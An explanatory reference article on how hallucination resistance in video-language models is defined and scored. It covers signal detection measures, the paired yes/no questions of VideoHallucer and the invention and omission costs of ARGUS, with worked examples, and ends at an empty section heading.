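# Measuring hallucination resistance in video-language models

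## What hallucination resistance means and how it is scored

A video-language model takes a video and a written prompt and answers in text. People use these models to caption clips, search recordings and answer questions about what happens in them. The answers are usually fluent, but some describe things that the video does not show. Researchers call these claims hallucinations. Hallucination resistance is how well a model avoids them, and researchers try to measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of videos and questions with known answers.

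### From frames to text

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design of video-language models. The system samples still frames from the video. A visual encoder, a neural network that has learned to represent images or clips, turns the frames into lists of numbers. A connector converts those numbers into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then processes them together with the prompt and produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

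Some of a video's information is lost before it reaches the language model. *Molmo2* (2026) reports on an open model that samples two frames a second, usually up to a maximum of 128, and spreads them evenly over any video longer than 64 seconds. In a ten-minute video, that is about one frame every 4.7 seconds. A glass can fall and a hand can right it between two frames, so the encoder receives no trace of the event. Another open model, described in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), defaults to one frame a second and 256 frames. The connector compresses the input further, and Wu and colleagues note that strong compression can remove brief events, small objects and relations between distant moments. The language model has learned from its training data which things usually go together, so it can complete a sentence even when the frames don't contain the evidence.

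An invented object may come directly from such associations. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: if captions in the training data often mention a phone alongside a person, a model may report a phone when only a person is in view. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "The person is standing up" as a boundary case between inventing an action and getting the order wrong. A model that outputs this sentence has invented an action if the person stays seated throughout, but if the person goes from standing to sitting, the model has detected a real change of posture and reversed its order.

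### What counts as a hallucination

In their survey of the field, Huang and colleagues define a video hallucination as coherent, plausible output that contradicts the observable evidence in the video. They sort hallucinations into two types. In dynamic distortion, the model gets the order, duration or number of repetitions of visible events wrong, or confuses one person or scene with another. In content fabrication, the model makes claims that have no visual evidence, which it may base on familiar pairings of objects, scenes and actions, or on the soundtrack rather than the picture.

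The second family doesn't fit the definition well, because the survey counts actions that lack visual support even when nothing in the video contradicts them. In practice, the survey therefore leans towards a wider definition, in which a claim is a hallucination if the video either contradicts it or fails to support it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early surveys of text models called output that contradicts the source "intrinsic hallucination" and output that adds unverifiable information "extrinsic hallucination".

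The *INFACT* benchmark (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "hallucination" beyond contradictions of the video (faithfulness errors) to include contradictions of verifiable world knowledge (factuality errors). *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for text models, instead treats hallucination and factuality as separate.

The choice changes the hallucination count. In an invented example, a model is shown a silent clip of a tourist photographing the Eiffel Tower and answers, "A tourist photographs the Eiffel Tower, completed in 1789, for her sister."

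| Claim in the answer | Video contradicts it | Video contradicts or does not support it | Video or world knowledge contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tourist photographs the Eiffel Tower | no | no | no |
| The tower was completed in 1789 | no | yes | yes |
| The picture is for her sister | no | yes | no |

The same answer contains no hallucinations, two or one, depending on the definition. Correcting the date to 1889 would remove any hallucination under the INFACT definition. The count under the wider definition would stay the same, because the clip does not show the correct construction date either, so a strict scorer would penalise a true statement.

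Question wording can narrow the gap between the definitions. If a video shows no dog, the claim that there is a dog in the room may only be unsupported, since the dog could be behind the sofa. Leng and colleagues instead ask "Did you see [object/event] in the video?", so a false "yes" contradicts the video. Free descriptions aren't constrained by a question's wording in this way, so the designers of a benchmark that scores them have to specify which definition they apply.

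### Resistance as a probability

Resistance is then the chance that a model avoids hallucination on an item drawn from some population. Write D for a distribution of videos and prompts, and M(v, q) for the answer of model M to prompt q about video v:

R(M, D) = probability that M(v, q) contains no hallucination, when (v, q) comes from D

A benchmark score estimates R for the distribution D that the benchmark samples. A score reported without D is incomplete, like a car tyre's failure rate reported without the road and speed.

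The results of Leng and colleagues show how much D matters. Two parts of their benchmark contain questions about things absent from the picture. The first uses stock clips, and its questions are about objects and events that are common in captions or often appear together. The second uses clips that defy common sense, such as one of a black banana, and its questions are about the common-sense version. On the stock clips, the model PLLaVA correctly answered "no" to 93.0% of the questions about absent things, compared with 88.0% for LLaVA-OneVision. On the clips that defy common sense, PLLaVA scored 52.0% and LLaVA-OneVision 69.5%. Each part has 200 such questions, so PLLaVA was ahead by ten answers on the first and behind by 35 on the second. Even so, no single figure for "resistance" could describe either model.

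D should include prompts as well as videos. *Tone Matters* (2026) reports that hallucination in vision-language models changes as prompts become more insistently worded, but the change is not steady and differs between models. The metric itself can also fail on a new distribution. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) found that a hallucination metric that separates systems on its original videos can saturate on others.

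### Three properties under one name

Researchers use the word "resistance", and scores that stand in for it, for at least three properties. This division is the reference's own.

The simplest meaning of hallucination resistance is a low error rate on ordinary questions. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a suite of trustworthiness tests for video models, grades multiple-choice answers and treats higher accuracy as fewer hallucinations. The best models average about 65%. That average includes questions with deliberately deceptive context, on which the 19 models tested averaged 32.7%, so it does not measure performance on ordinary questions alone.

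Discriminability is the ability to tell true statements about a video from false ones, regardless of any bias towards "yes" or "no". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a system may hallucinate because it cannot tell true from false, or because it needs too little evidence before it asserts something. These causes need different fixes, and an error rate alone does not distinguish them.

Steadiness is the ability to keep to a right answer when the input is misleading. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, put false captions on videos and define a "Hallucination Resistance Rate" as accuracy on the altered clips. The "Resist Rate" of Yang and colleagues has a different denominator. It is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean video that the model still answers correctly after blurring, false subtitles or similar interference. Suppose one model gets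 40 of 100 questions right on the clean video and still gets 38 of those right under interference, while another gets 80 right and then 64 of those. The first model has the higher Resist Rate, 95% against 80%, although the second keeps more correct answers.

### Why silence scores well

A model that refuses every question, or answers "no" whenever it is asked whether something is present, would be useless but would score perfectly on a count of false claims that an object is present.

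Kim and colleagues argue that "I don't know" should not count as a hallucination, since it warns the user, whereas a confident error does not. The argument is persuasive, but not counting refusals as errors makes it easier for a model to improve its score by refusing more often. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty separately from hallucination, which few papers seem to do. In their audit of text-model papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 23% distinguished detecting hallucination from estimating uncertainty.

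Any resistance score should therefore be reported with a measure of coverage, which is how much the model said of what it could correctly have said. For a caption, coverage is the share of the video's events that the caption mentions. When a model may decline to answer, coverage includes the share of questions it answers. When the model must choose between "yes" and "no", the hit rate measures coverage. It is the share of "yes" answers among questions whose correct answer is "yes". The false-alarm rate is the share of "yes" answers among questions whose correct answer is "no".

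Leng and colleagues report both quantities under other names. Their "Perception Accuracy" is the hit rate, and their "Hallucination Resistance" is the share of questions about absent things that a model correctly answers "no", or one minus the false-alarm rate. Across the whole benchmark, the model GroundingGPT scored 96.6% on Perception Accuracy and 14.3% on Hallucination Resistance because it answered "yes" to nearly every question.

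### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory, a method from experimental psychology, combines the two rates. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to models that must say whether two photographs show the same animal. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Discriminability, d′, is zero for a model that says "yes" equally often to true and false statements. The criterion, c, measures answer bias and is negative for a model that leans towards "yes" and positive for one that leans towards "no".

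The formulas follow from a model that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes for human memory tests. Each statement produces internal evidence, which varies around d′/2 for true statements and around −d′/2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The answer is "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds c. It follows that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and averaging the two gives −c. The formulas can be used without assuming that a neural network works this way internally. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses the theory to decompose performance and makes no claim about the underlying process.

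For example, a developer might test a model on 100 questions whose answer is "yes" and 100 whose answer is "no", apply a mitigation method (a change to training or decoding meant to reduce hallucination), and then test the model again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| Correct "no" answers (one minus false-alarm rate) | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy over all 200 questions | 75% | 75% |
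| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Resistance as Leng and colleagues define it has risen by 30 points because the model now says "no" more readily. It tells true from false exactly as well as before. The yes-rate, the share of all questions answered "yes", also fell from 65% to 35% on a set where "yes" is the correct answer to 50% of the questions. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses the difference between the yes-rate and the true share of "yes" answers as its most direct measure of bias.

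Something similar happens with real models. In Leng and colleagues' results, VideoLLaMA2 has a Hallucination Resistance of 81.1% and a hit rate of 71.7%, while Gemini-1.5-flash has a resistance of 64.2% and a hit rate of 88.4%. Calculated from these pooled rates, d′ is 1.46 for VideoLLaMA2 and 1.56 for Gemini-1.5-flash, which reverses the ranking. The reversal is fragile, since averaging d′ over the benchmark's six parts gives 1.67 and 1.66. The two models discriminate about equally well, and the 17-point gap in resistance is mostly due to Gemini-1.5-flash's greater tendency to answer "yes". On one set of questions about sounds, Reka-core correctly answered "no" 76.0% of the time, but its hit rate was only 25.0%. It answered "yes" about as often for absent sounds as for present ones, which gives a d′ of 0.03.

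If H or F is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite. The usual remedy is to replace x "yes" answers out of n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1) before converting. With that correction, a model that answers "no" to all 200 questions in the invented test gets a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2.58. A harder problem arises when every model has a hit rate near 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that d′ and c then both depend only on the false-alarm rate, so they can no longer separate discrimination from bias. A benchmark whose "yes" questions are too easy has this problem even if its "no" questions test carefully for hallucination.

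### When the score becomes the target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A benchmark score tracks hallucination resistance only as long as the changes that raise the score also make a model more faithful to the video. Developers who work towards the score will find changes that raise it without making the model more faithful, often without looking for them.

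Here this takes the form of benchmark-specific tuning, which means choosing training data, prompts or decoding settings by their effect on one benchmark, or on material that shares its videos, question templates or balance of answers. As a result, the score rises by more than resistance does elsewhere. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If 80% of a benchmark's questions had the answer "no", the change in the invented example would raise accuracy from 66% to 84% without changing d′, and a developer who kept the best-scoring setting would keep it.

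Mitigation methods often share source material with the benchmarks used to test them, which does not prove that their gains are limited to those benchmarks. Qi and colleagues train their method on more than 7,000 samples built from LLaVA-Video, a public dataset that is also one of the three sources of their benchmark. A gain on that benchmark cannot establish that the method works on other videos with misleading captions, though it may well do so. More than half of the 19 benchmarks in the survey by Huang and colleagues were introduced together with their own mitigation method. The survey also lists each mitigation method's gain on its primary benchmark, and the gains in accuracy range from 1.6 to 36.5 points. These gains were measured with different videos, questions and starting models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

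## VideoHallucer: yes/no questions scored in pairs

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of paired yes/no questions, and researchers were still reporting scores on it in October 2026. In each pair, a basic question asks about something the video shows, and a hallucinated question introduces something it doesn't. For a clip of a woman slicing a lemon, an invented pair might be "Is the woman slicing a lemon?" and "Is the woman slicing an onion?" A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so answering "no" to everything earns no credit.

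### Categories and counts

The benchmark has 948 videos and five categories of question. Three categories concern the content of the video: objects and their relations, the order of events, and fine details. The other two concern factual and non-factual extrinsic hallucinations, which go beyond what the video shows. Clips last 7 seconds on average in the object-relation category and just over three minutes in the two extrinsic categories.

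Papers report different numbers of questions. Wang and colleagues' project page gives 200 for each category but 1,800 in total. These figures are consistent if each category has 200 pairs, which makes 2,000 questions, and the two extrinsic categories share their 200 basic questions, which reduces the total to 1,800. Those two categories also seem to share their videos, because the video counts for all the categories add up to 948 only if the 200 videos in these two are counted once.

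Researchers who ran the benchmark in 2026 seem to have used slightly fewer pairs. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 976 pairs, or 1,952 yes/no answers. The scores of unmodified models in *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fit the same total. Video-LLaVA's 16.80% is 164 pairs out of 976, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 38.01% is 371. The best-supported count is therefore 976. Gong and colleagues list 1,800 questions, but all 15 of their VideoHallucer scores are multiples of 1/1,200 (88.25%, for instance, is 1,059 out of 1,200). That would fit an average over six categories of 200 pairs, though this is a guess.

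Differences in procedure matter more than the missing pairs. Video-LLaVA scores 17.8% on the leaderboard of Wang and colleagues and 16.8% in the tests by Gao and colleagues, but 27.9% in those by Cai and colleagues. Cai and colleagues average the five categories with equal weight, whereas Gao and colleagues seem to report the share of all pairs answered correctly. The categories are too close in size for this to explain a gap of 11 points. More likely causes are the prompt wording, the number of frames and the way software extracts a "yes" or "no" from a longer answer. Comparing VideoHallucer scores across papers is therefore risky, even for a model with the same name.

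### The five official measures

The leaderboard reports three accuracies. Basic accuracy is the share of basic questions that a model answers correctly, and hallucinated accuracy is the same share for hallucinated questions. Paired accuracy, which the leaderboard calls "overall", is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. Software can score all three by matching words, without a second language model to judge the answers.

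Paired accuracy cannot exceed the lower of basic and hallucinated accuracy. A model with 90% basic accuracy and 40% hallucinated accuracy gets at most 40% of pairs right, and at least 30%, because its errors can affect at most 70% of pairs. Within that range, paired accuracy is higher when more of the errors fall on the same pairs.

The other two measures concern answer bias. *VideoHallucer* shares them with *HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark for vision-language models that gives their formulas:

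yes-percentage difference = ("yes" answers − questions whose right answer is "yes") / all questions

false-positive ratio = wrong answers that are "yes" / all wrong answers

An unbiased model has a yes-percentage difference near 0 and a false-positive ratio near 0.5. The false-positive ratio is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, but it is a share of the model's errors rather than of the hallucinated questions. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 10 of 100 hallucinated questions and gets every basic question right, its false-alarm rate is 10%, but its false-positive ratio is 1. The ratio describes the direction of a model's errors, not their number. *HallusionBench* treats a very strong bias as a reason to stop the analysis, since such a model gives the same answer whatever the question. *EmotionHallucer* (2025), a later benchmark about emotions, uses both measures and the same kind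 of question pair.

These measures can also be used to check whether the right answer is "yes" to every basic question and "no" to every hallucinated one. If so, half of all questions have the answer "yes". VideoChat2 has a basic accuracy of 29.7%, a hallucinated accuracy of 25.8% and a yes-percentage difference of −0.24, so it must have answered "yes" to 26% of all questions. Its 29.7% on the basic half then implies 22.3% on the hallucinated half. Those false "yes" answers should make up 0.15 of all its errors, which matches the false-positive ratio on the leaderboard. The same calculation works to within 0.02 for all 18 models listed there. It fails for the row of human scores, for no obvious reason, but the agreement across the models is strong evidence that the answer key follows this pattern.

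The check also shows that some models often answer neither "yes" nor "no". VideoChat2 said "no" to 25.8% of the hallucinated questions, "yes" to 22.3%, and something else to about 52%. The scoring counts these other responses as wrong, so a model may score low partly because it fails to follow the answer format.

### What guessing scores

A model that ignores the video and answers "yes" with probability p gets p of the basic questions right and 1 − p of the hallucinated ones. If it guesses independently on each question, its paired accuracy is p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p is one half.

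| Strategy | Basic | Hallucinated | Paired | Yes-percentage difference | False-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.50 | 1 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.50 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" at random nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 9% | +0.40 | 0.90 |

Each of these strategies would get 50% ordinary accuracy over all the questions. Scoring the questions in pairs distinguishes the strategies, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

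VideoChatGPT's leaderboard results are almost the same as those in the last row of this table, for a model that answers without watching the video. It scores 92.8% on basic questions, 10.4% on hallucinated questions and 6.4% on pairs, with a yes-percentage difference of 0.40 and a false-positive ratio of 0.89.

Ten of the 18 models on the leaderboard have a paired accuracy below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Some of them can still distinguish true statements from false ones. Video-LLaVA, for example, answers 95.1% of basic questions and 20.3% of hallucinated questions correctly, which gives a d′ of about 0.8, compared with 0 for random guessing. Its paired accuracy is below 25% because it answers "yes" to most questions of both kinds.

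Wang and colleagues conclude that existing models are better at detecting facts than at identifying hallucinations. Every model on the leaderboard does score higher on basic questions than on hallucinated ones. But a bias towards answering "yes" raises basic accuracy and lowers hallucinated accuracy, so models with a single ability and a biased threshold would show the same pattern. The accuracies alone therefore don't establish that detecting facts and identifying hallucinations are separate skills.

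### Five systems with nearly the same discriminability

Gong and colleagues tested five systems on VideoHallucer as part of a wider study of video agents, which split the work of answering into stages. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are ordinary video-language models. Video-R1 is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, VideoMind-7B uses separate modules for different stages, and EVA is a framework of several agents that locate, observe and answer.

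The first three columns of figures below come from their paper. The last three are the reference's own arithmetic.

| System | Basic | Hallucinated | Paired | d′ | c | Paired accuracy expected without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.58% | 68.83% | 49.58% | 1.15 | −0.09 | 51.5% |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.25% | 64.58% | 46.83% | 1.09 | −0.17 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.42% | 64.25% | 46.58% | 1.09 | −0.18 | 49.9% |
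| Video-R1 | 81.08% | 55.50% | 42.58% | 1.02 | −0.37 | 48.3% |
| EVA | 88.25% | 45.83% | 39.08% | 1.08 | −0.65 | 49.8% |

Basic accuracy is the hit rate H, and the false-alarm rate F is one minus hallucinated accuracy. For EVA, H is 0.8825 and F is 0.5417, so z(H) is 1.19 and z(F) is 0.10. Their difference, d′, is 1.08, and minus half their sum, the criterion c, is −0.65. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a d′ of 1.15 and a c of −0.09. EVA tells true statements from false ones almost as well as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it is much more biased toward answering "yes".

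The two systems are 10.5 points apart on paired accuracy. If each system kept its d′ but had a criterion of zero, meaning no bias toward yes or no, it would answer a share Φ(d′/2) of each kind of question correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two answers in a pair were also independent, paired accuracy would be the square of that share. EVA would get 70.6% of each kind right and 49.8% of the pairs. Across the five systems, paired accuracy would range only from 48.3% to 51.5%, so most of the actual spread reflects answer bias.

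The answers within a pair are not quite independent. EVA's paired accuracy is 39.1%, below the 40.4% obtained by multiplying its basic and hallucinated accuracies. For the other four systems, the gap is between 1.7 and 2.6 points. A system seems slightly more likely to answer "yes" to the hallucinated question when it answers "yes" to the basic one. The gaps are similar enough that they don't change the result much.

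Sampling error could account for the remaining differences in d′. With about a thousand pairs, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The widest gap, between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1, is 0.13, which is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the errors are independent. Because the systems answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might detect a smaller difference, but these totals aren't enough to rank the systems by discriminability.

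Video-R1 is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its basic accuracy is 6.5 points higher than the base model's, but its hallucinated accuracy is 13.3 points lower. The extra training may have made the model more likely to answer "yes" without improving its ability to check statements against the video. Differences in prompts or frame counts could also have contributed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

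#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation pools all the categories. A system could discriminate well on seven-second clips and badly on three-minute ones, or lean towards "yes" in one category and "no" in another, and the pooled d′ would not show either difference. Calculating a separate d′ for each category would be better, but this requires each category's accuracy on basic and hallucinated questions.

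It also assumes, as d′ does, that the evidence for "yes" is normally distributed with equal variance for true and false statements. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per system are not enough to check this. A researcher could test it by varying how much evidence a system needs to answer "yes" and checking whether d′ stays constant.

The riskiest assumption is that every wrong answer to a hallucinated question was a "yes". If EVA had given neither answer to 10% of those questions, its false-alarm rate would be 44.2% instead of 54.2%, and its d′ would rise from 1.08 to 1.33. This is plausible because in a different experiment in the same paper, EVA at first refused to answer 20% of questions when it had no access to a tool. Publishing the number of answers that were neither "yes" nor "no" would show whether the assumption holds.

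### Why a leaning towards "yes" still counts against a model

The five systems are not equally resistant to hallucination, even though their d′ values are similar. When a question contains a false statement, EVA answers "yes" about 54% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 31% of the time. If someone asks whether a cyclist ran a red light and gets a false "yes", it makes little difference to them whether the model couldn't see the light properly or was biased towards "yes". It is therefore right that paired accuracy penalises this bias.

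How heavily it should be penalised is less clear. Paired accuracy gives basic and hallucinated questions equal weight, but users may not ask them equally often. At the rates above, EVA would give more correct answers than Qwen2.5-VL-7B only if the true answer were "yes" to more than about 63% of questions. Which kind of error is worse also depends on the use. Someone searching hours of footage for a missing child may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one sighting, whereas someone relying on a model's answer as evidence would usually accept more misses to avoid a false alarm.

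Bias may also be easier to fix than poor discriminability. A developer with access to the scores a model assigns to "yes" and "no" can have it answer "yes" only when the "yes" score leads by a larger margin, whereas better discriminability would require the model to extract or use more information from the video. But a margin that balances the answers on VideoHallucer may not do so on other data.

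Papers should therefore report basic and hallucinated accuracy alongside the paired score. Cai and colleagues report only paired accuracy for VideoHallucer, so readers can't calculate d′ for their systems. Gao and colleagues include both bias measures, and the yes-percentage difference fell from 0.36 to 0.05 as their method raised Video-LLaVA's paired accuracy from 16.8% to 27.5%.

### How to read a paired score

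A high paired score is easier to interpret than a low one. A model that gets 85% of pairs right must answer at least 85% of each kind of question correctly, and under the equal-variance model its d′ must be at least 2.07. A change in bias alone can't produce that score. A score of 18% has several possible explanations, including weak discriminability, a strong bias toward yes or no, and frequent answers in the wrong format.

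Models with different middling scores can also have nearly the same d′. GPT-4o scored 53.3% on the leaderboard and PLLaVA-34B, an open model, scored 45%, but their accuracies give d′ values of 1.33 and 1.35. GPT-4o was about equally accurate on basic and hallucinated questions (75.1% and 74.2%), while PLLaVA-34B scored 90.8% on basic questions and only 50.8% on hallucinated ones. GPT-4o was better at avoiding false "yes" answers, but the result doesn't show that it was better at distinguishing what was in the videos from what wasn't.

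The leaderboard's newest scores for proprietary frontier models are 53.3% for GPT-4o (June 2024) and 37.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024). Human participants scored 85%. Both models are several generations old, so the gap of more than 30 points between them and humans is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Gemini's score should also be read with caution, because its bias figures imply that roughly 11% of its responses to hallucinated questions were neither "yes" nor "no".

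A model that matched the human score would have shown only that it can judge claims supplied in yes/no questions about these 948 videos. When asked to describe a video, the model has to choose its own claims, and it may invent details that none of the benchmark's questions test.

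## ARGUS: captions scored for invention and for omission

*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) tests free description by comparing a model's caption with a detailed reference description of the same video. It gives each model two error scores. The hallucination cost rises when the caption says things the reference doesn't support, and the omission cost rises when the caption leaves out things the reference includes. The benchmark needs both because a model could avoid any hallucination cost by returning an empty caption.

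### From choosing answers to writing captions

Rawal and colleagues report that video-language models hallucinate far more when they write freely than when they choose between given answers. In one example, LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that a clip showed one chameleon, but when it captioned the same clip, it described more than one, perhaps because the animal changes colour partway through.

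They also found that a model can answer some of the questions in existing benchmarks from the text alone. Without the videos, GPT-4o got 32.5% of a sample of VideoHallucer pairs right, and 61.3% in one subcategory. Random guessing would get 25%.

The appendix to *ARGUS* describes a more direct test of the difference between writing and checking. For 50 videos, Rawal and colleagues took each sentence of a model's caption and asked the same model whether it was true. Accuracy on this check correlated at −0.48 with the hallucination cost. They take this moderate correlation as evidence that writing and checking are partly separate abilities. However, the result is hard to interpret. If models called all their own sentences true, their accuracy on the check would equal the share of their sentences that were true, and this alone would produce a strong negative correlation. The test also doesn't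 compare error rates in the two tasks.

*Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) gives such a comparison for one model on both halves of EventHallusion, a benchmark of unusual events. The model scored 63.3% on yes/no questions and 38.7% on descriptions. The lower score on descriptions agrees with Rawal and colleagues, but guessing earns about half the marks on yes/no questions and almost none on descriptions, so the 25-point gap overstates the difference in ability.

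### How a caption becomes two costs

Scoring starts with a reference caption of m sentences and a model's caption of n sentences. The judge is a language model, GPT-4o by default, which is given both captions but not the video. It labels each sentence in the model's caption with a type (summary, visual description or dynamic action) and a verdict, and cites the reference sentence that serves as evidence, if there is one. The verdict is "entailment" if the reference supports the sentence, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "undetermined" if the reference does neither.

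ARGUS gives a penalty of 1 to each sentence labeled contradicted or undetermined. It therefore uses the wider definition of hallucination, but checks sentences against the reference caption instead of the video. A supported summary or visual description gets no penalty. A supported action gets no penalty if the scoring program matches it to its evidence sentence, but a penalty of 1 if the program matches it to any other sentence.

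The program then checks the order of events. Each pair of supported actions that appears in the wrong order adds a penalty, λ, of 0.1. If a caption has a man drinking his coffee before he pours it, the swap costs a tenth as much as an invented sentence. The program finds the cheapest overall matching with dynamic programming, which builds the best complete solution from the best partial ones:

D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min over k of [D(i − 1, k) + P(k, j)]

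D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i sentences when sentence i goes with reference sentence j. C(i, j) is the cost of that match, and P(k, j) is λ times the number of earlier actions that the program has matched to a point later than j in the reference. Dividing by the worst possible cost allows captions of different lengths to be compared:

hallucination cost = 100 × (lowest total cost) / [(n − d) + λ × d(d − 1)/2]

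Here d is the number of supported action sentences. For the omission cost, the judge instead decides whether the model's caption supports each sentence of the reference caption.

Under the printed formula, the hallucination cost depends on what kinds of sentences a caption contains, so it isn't simply the percentage that are hallucinated. Suppose a caption has four unsupported sentences and six supported ones in the right order. If the six are visual descriptions, the cost is 4/10, or 40%. If they are actions, d is 6, the denominator falls to 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.5, and the cost is 73%. Two models with the same number of errors can therefore get very different costs because one describes more actions. Rawal and colleagues have published their code, so users can check whether it follows the printed formula.

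Errors in event order hardly affect the result. According to the appendix, order penalties make up at most about 4% of a model's total cost and are close to zero for most models. Rawal and colleagues suggest that weak models describe too few real actions to put them in the wrong order, and that strong models mostly get the order right. The small value of λ must also help keep these penalties low.

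### The videos and the scores

The test set has 500 videos with an average length of 26 seconds. About 63% come from free stock-footage sites, 25% from Panda-70M, a collection of YouTube clips, and 12% from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings. About 4% come from miscellaneous sources, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Gong and colleagues note that ARGUS uses a separate set of videos from the other benchmarks in their comparison.

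Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 of them open, and usually gave each one 16 frames per video. Gemini-2.0-Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, and InternVL2-4B the highest, at 80%. GPT-4o scored about 44%. Among open models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO had the lowest hallucination cost, at 45%, but its omission cost was 85%, compared with around 60% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. They suggest that the LLaVA model "plays it safe" by leaving out uncertain content. They ran the proprietary models in February 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

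Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost, partly because the references are long. In the appendix's estimate of computing costs, the average reference is 477 tokens long and the average model caption is 234. A caption half as long as the reference will probably miss much of it even if every sentence is true.

The absolute costs also seem to depend on details of the set-up. To test sensitivity to the prompt, Rawal and colleagues generated several captions for each of 50 randomly chosen clips and found standard errors of about 1.6 to 3 points. But on those clips Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a hallucination cost of about 62% and MiniCPM-V-2.6 had one of 67% to 69%, while both scored below 50% on the full set. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the paper gives no other explanation.

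### Lowering the cost by saying less

Suppose a model describes a market stall in ten sentences, and the reference caption also has ten. All of the model's sentences are visual descriptions, so each cost is a simple percentage. The reference supports six of them, and each of those six covers one reference sentence. The other four invent a dog, a bicycle, a clock and a pair of glasses.

The developer now has the model delete the five sentences in which its confidence is lowest. This removes the inventions about the bicycle, the clock and the glasses, but also two true sentences about the wet pavement and the handwritten price signs. The dog stays because the model's confidence in that sentence was high. The table also shows an alternative in which the model keeps all ten sentences but replaces two of the inventions with correct statements that match the reference.

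| Caption | Sentences | Unsupported | Hallucination cost | Omission cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Five least certain sentences deleted | 5 | 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Two inventions corrected | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

Both changes halve the hallucination cost, so a leaderboard that reported only this cost would rank them equally, even though one version has lost two true statements and the other has gained two. The deletion resembles a shift in answer bias on yes/no questions, because the score improves without the model learning anything new about the video.

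Something similar may have happened in a real test on ARGUS. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning* includes results for FastVid, a method that speeds up a model by discarding much of the visual input before it reaches the language model. With only 10% of that input left, the hallucination cost fell from 55.1% to 51.5%, while the omission cost rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. The model probably described less, or described things more vaguely, since it is unlikely to have interpreted the video more accurately with a tenth of the input. However, the paper doesn't report caption lengths for this test.

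Training can have the same effect. *EVA-Cap* (2026) reports that when a video captioner was trained with an extra reward for precision, its captions became shorter and contained fewer hallucinations in total, but missed more events. Hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes a mitigation method for still images that cut average caption length from 61.1 to 29.6 words and the share of real objects mentioned from 0.78 to 0.70. The method still reduced hallucination when the original and modified models had the same token limit, which the paper takes as evidence that brevity doesn't explain the whole reduction. But at a limit of 64 tokens, the modified model's captions averaged 27.9 words and the original's averaged 49.5, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from brevity.

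Comparisons between models can hide this trade-off. Across the 23 models in ARGUS, those that invented more also tended to omit more, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two costs. For *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected captions that six recent models wrote for 196 short clips. In the paper's figures, the share of captions with a factual error and the share with an important omission have a correlation of about −0.02. Neither result contradicts the invented example, because a more capable model can both invent less and omit less, while changing only how much a single model says will usually reduce one problem and worsen the other.

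### Whether to combine the costs

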